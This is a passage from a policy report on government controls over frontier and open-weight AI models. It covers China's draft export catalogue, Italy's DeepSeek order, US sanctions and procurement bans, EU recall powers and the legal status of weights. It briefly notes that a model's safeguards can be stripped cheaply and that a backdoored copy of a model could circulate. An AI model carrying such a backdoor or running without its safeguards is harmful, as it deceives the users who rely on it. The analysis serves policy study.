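Foreign politicians reacted mainly to their dependence on American companies. French president Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit on 17 June that it was a "good thing" for American officials to recognise the dangers of advanced models, but called the response "strictly nationalist". According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switch access off like a light. He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation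 failed.

Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron discussed giving trusted partners access to the models. Nine days later, the United States adopted this approach for selected American organisations. A list of trusted partners would restore a foreign ally's access, but the ally would still depend on Washington, which could remove it from the list.

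French politicians who rarely agree drew similar conclusions. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a "digital colony" of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty. Politicians in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also raised concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

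Christakis rejects the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe, because Americans lost the models too. He also warns Europeans against giving up the best defensive tools out of anger. His first point is convincing about the motive, but hospitals and banks still have to plan for losing a service overnight, whether or not the US government meant to harm them.

Companies and governments that offered open models saw an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, advertising it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but large models take too long to train for Z.ai to have built GLM-5.2 in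 response, so it must have been close to releasing the model anyway.

Reinsch has seen foreign buyers react this way to American controls before, on products such as night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. They turned to other suppliers or developed alternatives, even when these were worse at first. For AI, the easiest alternative may be a downloaded model that no government can switch off. Speeches and advertisements don't show how many customers switched after June, but another order of this kind could not cut off those who did.

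## China's proposal to control weights and leave services free

In October 2026, four months after the US order against Anthropic, two Chinese ministries proposed a nearly opposite policy. Under their draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to send the weights of a leading model abroad, but foreigners could use the same model over the internet without a licence.

### The draft and the duty already in force

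On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

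The catalogue dates from 2001 and is separate from China's controls on goods with military uses, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

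The new bans and licence requirements were probably still proposals in early December. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by then. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times after the consultation ended, still described the measures as proposed. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, also describes them that way, though its text seems to date from the consultation period.

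Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies from China has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, even if the export was already under way. This part of the announcement applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ITHome (2026), a technology site that reprints the ministry's answers to reporters, lists three actions that require registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party become the owner or controller of technology inside China. The ministry can add others. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives a licence to use model weights as an example.

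Registration is a filing rather than an approval (National Law Review, 2026), so it gives the ministry advance notice but no veto. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing models openly. If so, and if Kimi K3.1 Pro meets one of the draft's thresholds, Moonshot may have had to register the model before publishing its weights in early November.

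### Which models the draft covers

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights and key checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that a developer saves during training. It also includes the underlying source code, the architecture's design, and techniques for improving training or speeding up inference. A company might therefore need a licence even if it sends a foreign partner only its software for running a model quickly and keeps the weights in China.

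At present, the number of parameters matters more than training compute. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models from Alibaba. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Training compute also understates the capability of models like K3, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token.

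A developer could avoid the parameter limit by keeping its model just under 2 trillion. But models are growing quickly, and Alibaba said in September that it planned to develop some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, The Straits Times reports.

The ranking condition's coverage is harder to predict. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, but doesn't name any. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or usage. If OpenRouter counts as one of these platforms, the six Chinese models among its nine most used in one week of November would meet the condition whatever their size, though any weights already public would be exempt. A new model has no public ranking yet, so the developer of a smaller model might avoid the condition by publishing the weights on the day it announces the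 model.

The draft would also restrict some models because of their training data. It would ban exports of models that provide services after training on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes an exception for models whose use of important data doesn't exceed 0.1%, if the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. Without an exception, a model could need a licence even if the data never left China.

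Some entries concern a model's cyber skills rather than its size. The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology that generates malicious code, alters it to escape detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities and exceeds certain benchmarks. It isn't clear when a general-purpose model with strong cyber skills would count as either technology.

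### One model and six routes abroad

Suppose the catalogue takes effect as drafted, and a Chinese developer has just finished a model with 3 trillion parameters. The developer used no core or important data, none of the bans cover the model, and nobody else has the weights. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026), the Commerce Ministry explains how it would treat the main ways of taking such a model abroad.

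If a bank in Singapore wants to run the model on its own machines, the developer needs an export licence to send it the weights. Licensing technology for use abroad counts as an export even if the developer keeps the intellectual property. Under the existing procedure for restricted technology, the exporter needs a letter of intent before substantive negotiations or signing, and then the export licence itself, according to National Law Review. The bank may find it easier to pay for a hosted service.

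**The developer's own foreign cloud.** The developer could instead run the model for the bank on the developer's own servers in Singapore. The bank would never receive the weights, but they would still leave China, so this is also an export. The ministry would allow automatic licensing where the risks are relatively controllable, and gave the developer's own overseas cloud as an example. A third party's cloud may not qualify, so putting a restricted model on Amazon Web Services, where Z.ai offers its models, might require an ordinary licence.

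American rules could be a larger obstacle to this route. A Chinese developer might get Beijing's permission to move its weights to a data centre it owns in Malaysia and still be unable to buy American chips to run them.

A developer needs no technology export licence if it keeps the weights in China and foreigners use the model remotely through an API, app, website or online software service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that model files or controlled technical documents sent to a customer need a separate assessment, and that rules on personal data and cybersecurity still apply.

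Publishing the weights of a new open-weight model would require a licence, but the ministry proposes to grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the developer files. According to National Law Review, a first release can't use the exemption for public technology, which covers only what is already public. The ministry has not yet defined the procedure or the conditions. If it can delay or refuse an application, the state could stop a release before anyone has a copy. Otherwise, the licence would be little more than a notice.

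The draft would not apply to weights that are already public. A company in Shanghai could send a copy of K3 abroad without a licence, even though the model exceeds the parameter limit. According to Akin, the exemption extends to every AI entry, including the banned technologies. It presumably covers only what a developer has published, so K3's unpublished training code and checkpoints could still need a licence, as could a modified K3 with unpublished weights. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the catalogue becomes final.

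**A light version on users' devices.** The ministry would also exempt "lightweight" local deployment from the controls on large models, even though the developer gives users a file that runs on a phone or laptop. It hasn't defined "lightweight". The full model would take about 1,500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the file would almost certainly have to be a heavily compressed version or a smaller model distilled from it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to rely on the label alone.

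The exception makes sense if the ministry wants to protect China's best technology, since a model small enough for a phone gives a rival much less than the original would. It makes less sense as protection against misuse, because users can run the model without supervision and a small model may retain dangerous capabilities.

### What has to leave China

According to the ministry, the main question in each case is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. BIS used similar reasoning in its cloud opinions. This test depends more on where the server is than on what the user can do. Someone in Jakarta might get identical answers from a server in Beijing and one in Singapore, but the weights have to leave China only if the server is in Singapore.

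The test is easier to apply than the nationality rule in the June order. A developer knows where it has sent its weights, so it wouldn't have to shut everyone out the way Anthropic did.

Neither the proposed exemption for light models nor the registration duty fits the test well. The duty can apply when a foreign party takes control of technology that stays in China. ChinaTalk connects this part of the duty with Manus, an agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Export rules would give the authorities another way to stop such a sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

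It is also uncertain how the ministry would treat hosted access to a model whose export it bans. Its answer about APIs refers to restricted models, which need a licence. If the rules cover only the movement of technology, they should not apply to a banned model that stays on a Chinese server either, but a developer who assumed so would be taking a risk.

Leaving services free also means that a foreign laboratory could distil a Chinese model through its API. The ministry may think China has little to lose from this while the strongest models are American. If Chinese models took the lead and their developers stopped publishing weights, China could lose much more by exempting services.

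### Security and bargaining power

The ministry cites safety as its reason for controlling AI technology. It warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said it wants AI to remain under human control. It also described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

Analysts see commercial and strategic motives as well. According to ChinaTalk, the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber skills and sensitive training data mainly protect the state. Officials may not separate the two, since Xi Jinping said in a 2020 speech that protecting intellectual property matters for national security. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, argues that China now leads in some technologies and can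 use them to counter American chip controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) also interprets China's October controls on other products, including tunnel boring machines, as an attempt to gain leverage.

For large models, the thresholds fit these commercial and strategic motives better than the safety one. Training efficiency and popularity are poor measures of danger, but they help identify technology that rivals would want. The entries on malicious code fit the safety motive much better.

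Neither motive explains why open releases would get an automatic licence. Publishing weights makes them available to criminals and gives foreign competitors free access to something the developer would need a licence to sell them. Beijing more likely wants to keep the users and trust that open models have won Chinese companies abroad. Requiring developers to file first would still make it easier to restrict releases later.

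Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, told them that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

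The draft may have encouraged these decisions, but it can't explain all of the caution. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for withholding its weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from training a worthwhile but imperfect way to reduce a model's cyber abilities.

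### The draft and the two American measures

The Chinese draft resembles ECCN 4E091, the American control on closed weights that BIS never enforced. Both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and neither restricts ordinary hosted access. Unlike 4E091, the Chinese draft does not exempt closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. A closed model with 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence after better models became free to download, until the ministry removed the entry or raised the limit. The ministry has promised to take outdated technology off the list.

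The proposed Chinese rules would help keep unpublished weights from spreading. Unlike the June order, they do not cover hosted services, so the Commerce Ministry could not use them to suspend one, although other Chinese laws might allow it.

| Measure | Closed weights | Published weights | Hosted access | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft | Yes, above the thresholds; automatic licences for some exports | No, once public; a first release needs an automatic licence | No, for restricted models | Apparently still a draft; registration duty in force |
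| ECCN 4E091 | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP, with some exemptions | No | No | Removed in November 2026 |
| June 2026 order | Yes, for two named models | Untested, since both models were closed | Yes, for all foreign persons | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |

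## What a state can do once weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, a state can still give orders to the companies that store the file, run it for customers or build products on it. Governments have used or considered several such orders since early 2025. Most of the adopted orders restrict a developer's own service or what officials may use at work, and do not restrict other copies.

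### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The company's free chatbot app became popular within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

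The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day earlier. That stopped new installations but didn't remove the app from phones that already had it. The Garante addressed its order to DeepSeek rather than to Italian internet providers, so access to the website depended mostly on whether DeepSeek complied.

The order didn't cover the weights. Italians could still download R1 from Hugging Face, or a smaller model DeepSeek had distilled from it that ran on an ordinary laptop. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their cloud services in the same week. An Italian company that switched to one of these hosts kept the model but stopped sending data to DeepSeek, as the Garante wanted. The same order would have done almost nothing for a government that wanted to keep R1's abilities from Italians.

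Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the order changed DeepSeek's use in Italy. The best comparison is with ChatGPT, which OpenAI closed to Italian users for about four weeks in April 2023 after a similar order from the Garante. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Programmers are better at avoiding blocks than most people, so the study is weak evidence about casual users. But DeepSeek's users could also switch to another host, which ChatGPT's users could not do because its weights were secret.

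### Washington's plans after Kimi K3

American officials were considering action against Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3 appeared. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Four days after Moonshot announced K3, Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, described a new push and warned that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

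After Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Sharma mentions reports of a third plan, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

If Moonshot were on the Entity List, American firms would need a licence to supply it with chips, software or unpublished technology. That could slow its next model. It wouldn't stop Americans from downloading or hosting K3, because downloading the file supplies nothing to Moonshot, and a host pays it at most a fee.

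Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to do business with a company. K3's licence requires large hosts to enter an agreement, which sanctions could forbid. A large American host would then have to drop K3 or break the licence. Small hosts and people who run K3 for themselves need no agreement, so they could probably continue. Sanctions law also exempts informational materials, which might protect the import of weights, particularly because the exemption favours existing works over works made to order.

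Sanctions on software that nobody controls have failed once in court. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a system that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the system's programs that nobody could alter or remove, because they were not property. Nobody can withdraw published weights either, though a developer like Moonshot still claims rights in its model through the licence.

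Liability for hosts would affect the most people, because many customers reach open-weight models through a few hubs and clouds. The TikTok law of 2024 set penalties for app stores and hosting companies of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. At that rate, a hub that let a million people download a banned model would risk a $5 billion penalty, and would probably delete the file immediately. An executive order couldn't create penalties of that size by itself, since it would have to rely on those in existing law.

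The Commerce Department has used existing law against foreign software before. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program to Americans and from updating the copies they had. People could lawfully keep using those copies, but an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates, while K3 would lose its value much more slowly.

A broad order could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own hardware to investigate a break-in at the company. A rule against hosting models for others might have allowed that, but a victim without such hardware would have needed someone else to host the model.

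As of early December, the administration does not appear to have taken any of these steps against Moonshot. Three security agencies named it among six Chinese companies in a September advisory about distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, but an advisory is only a warning. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in a separate case about trade secrets stolen from Google, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

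The companies added to the Entity List in November included Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but the government's stated reason for the listings was the risk that the companies would divert chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that any diversion had occurred. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. The listing doesn't prevent anyone from hosting or running Qwen.

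### Bans on government use

In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law to ban the import of all AI models from China, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. Congress has passed nothing like it, and Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. Such limits are easier to impose because any employer can decide what runs on its computers.

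The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists similar bans by the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department, Texas and Virginia. In December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

The Department of Homeland Security extended this approach to all civilian agencies. Its order, published on 20 October 2026, requires them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't keep the model by getting it from an American supplier. It excludes national security systems, which other officials are responsible for.

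Most accounts date the order itself to 24 July, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. Agencies had 60 days from the order to request an exception. If the order was issued on 24 July, that period ended four weeks before the public notice appeared.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, including its servers in China, the data it collects when someone opens an account, and vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. An agency that ran R1 on its own machines would avoid all of these problems. Only the concern that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses would still apply. The Senate's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, as described on Congress Docket, seems narrower because it targets DeepSeek's application and any successor application or service from its owner, the investment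 firm High Flyer.

The scope of the phrase "DeepSeek implementations" is unclear. DeepSeek made some smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers, and other developers have since adapted those models. A software supplier may not know that its product is based on one of them.

Under the usual contract clauses, federal contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors use any DeepSeek product, and must report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Companies that do no government work have no such duty. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the removal order doesn't ban private use.

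The order therefore stops agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek in government work, but doesn't apply to anyone else. It may also lead suppliers that sell the same product to public and private customers to drop DeepSeek entirely, because that could be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

Acting early can save a government money. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, but Sharma reports that approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and that the work is still unfinished after six years. A model is easier to replace than a radio mast, but it becomes harder to replace once an agency has built its software around it.

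### The European Union's power of recall

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before doing so, it may discuss the problem with the provider and make binding any promises the provider offers. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026.

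The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, and it presumes that risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By the usual estimate, K3 would pass that level after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for the smaller K2. The Act applies to foreign providers that offer a model in the EU, and publishing the weights for free doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk.

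The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means acting to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

A restriction on K3 might require Moonshot to stop offering the weights to people in the EU. A withdrawal would probably require it to take its official files off Hugging Face, which would stop new downloads from that page. A recall is harder to carry out, because Moonshot can't retrieve or disable other people's copies. It could close its own service in the EU, ask users to delete their copies and refuse to license large European hosts. DeepSeek couldn't even use R1's licence, because that licence has no revocation clause.

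A provider might still comply with the law without recovering any copies, because the definition refers to measures that aim at a result and doesn't require them to achieve it.

Article 93 applies to providers, so it doesn't directly cover a hub that stores someone else's file. It also doesn't cover most people who modify the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who adapts a model generally becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities have separate powers against AI systems that present a risk, and could use them against a European company that sells a chatbot based on K3.

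A recall would stop a provider that wants to do business in Europe from offering the model, and would inconvenience European companies that expect the provider's support. It would not affect private copies, and a developer with no European income or assets might ignore a fine.

### Whether weights are speech

An American ban on publishing or downloading weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wants to suppress a film, and prove its case there. A licensing office for weights that followed these rules could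 delay a release but would need a judge's agreement to block it.

The best-known precedent is a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

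An appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. According to Lawfare, it found the source code expressive enough for First Amendment protection even though the code also performed a function. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, which has had no legal force since. The full court never ruled, and Lawfare says the case ended in a settlement that let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have cited the panel's reasoning, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

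Free-speech protection is harder to establish for weights than for source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and the Bernstein panel stressed that it was not ruling on all software. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as a printed book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. K3's weights would fill nearly half a billion pages at 3,000 bytes a page. But researchers publish weights to share their results and let others study them, so a ban would restrict some scientific communication whatever courts decide about the weights themselves.

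A court could accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, was speech, but it upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, a ban on one model that had failed a test for weapons-related risks would have a better chance of surviving in court than a ban on every Chinese model.

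The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the TikTok law also gives the government only limited support for restricting public weights. The court relied mainly on the danger that China could collect data about Americans through the app. That concern applies to DeepSeek's app, but not to a copy of its R1 model on an American server, which sends no data to China.

The encryption controls also failed in practice. PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The government investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years without charging him. In 2000 it let people export most published encryption code after notifying the authorities. AI is easier to control in one respect, because K3 needs a server that few people own, whereas PGP ran on any home computer.

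### What a ban would look like

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a state could implement it. A ban could forbid any of several activities, and which operators it affects depends on which activities it forbids.

| What the law forbids | Whom it stops | Whom it inconveniences | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
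| Storing the weights for download | Hubs in the country | New users, who must find another source | Foreign hubs and people who already have a copy |
| Running the model for customers | Hosts in the country | Businesses that must change models or run their own copy | Foreign hosts and private users |
| Using the model in a business | Companies that obey the law | Firms with offices in several countries | Criminals and foreign intelligence services |
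| Downloading or possessing the weights | Cautious individuals and universities | Researchers who would need a permit | Anyone the police have no reason to search |

The first two are the easiest to enforce because a state can find the companies and check their public catalogues. A ban on possession would legally apply to the most people, but an encrypted copy of K3 looks like any other encrypted file, so the police would mostly find copies while investigating something else.

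A state could let hosts offer only models that have passed a test. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making market access depend on assessments of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, whatever country a model comes from. Moonshot earns money from hosts and from its own API, so such rules would give it a reason to test K3 more thoroughly. The rules would not change the incentives of someone who anonymously uploads a version without safeguards.

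The Atlantic Council article argues that states should "regulate conduct, not code". Unlike rules for hosts, laws against fraud and hacking already apply to people who use private copies. But these laws don't block misuse in advance, and they deter only people who expect to be caught.

### Foreign hosts and file sharing

A host in another country can undo much of what a national ban achieves. Chinese developers also publish weights on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. If Hugging Face removed K3, an American could look for it there. The United States has no general system for making internet providers block foreign websites. In 2012, after widespread protests, Congress abandoned a bill that would have created one to fight piracy. Italy has such a system for pirated football broadcasts, and in October 2024 it blocked part of Google Drive by mistake.

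Foreign hosts can also run the model for American customers. These hosts need to be paid, so a state can put pressure on banks and card companies, though customers can avoid this by paying in cryptocurrency. The larger problem is that a ban can send customers' data to China. A customer who used K3 through an American cloud kept their prompts in the United States. If a ban closes that service and the customer moves to Moonshot's API, the prompts go to a Chinese company, which is what the Garante and Homeland Security wanted to prevent.

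People can share the weights over BitTorrent without a host. At 100 megabits per second, K3 takes about 31 hours to download. That wait would deter a curious student, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal group.

A state can trace some people who share files, because participants can see one another's internet addresses, which is how film companies find people to sue. Prosecuting a few sharers might deter others in the same country, but some would hide their addresses or live abroad, and anyone with a complete copy could start sharing it again. Forcing a model off public sites also removes the official page where users can check that a file is genuine. Someone could circulate a version of K3 with a hidden backdoor, and careless users would be the most likely victims.

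A private user who has the K3 weights still needs a server to run them. A state can forbid cloud companies from offering K3 as a service, and they would probably obey. But a customer who rents a bare machine and loads K3 from a private disk would be much harder to detect.
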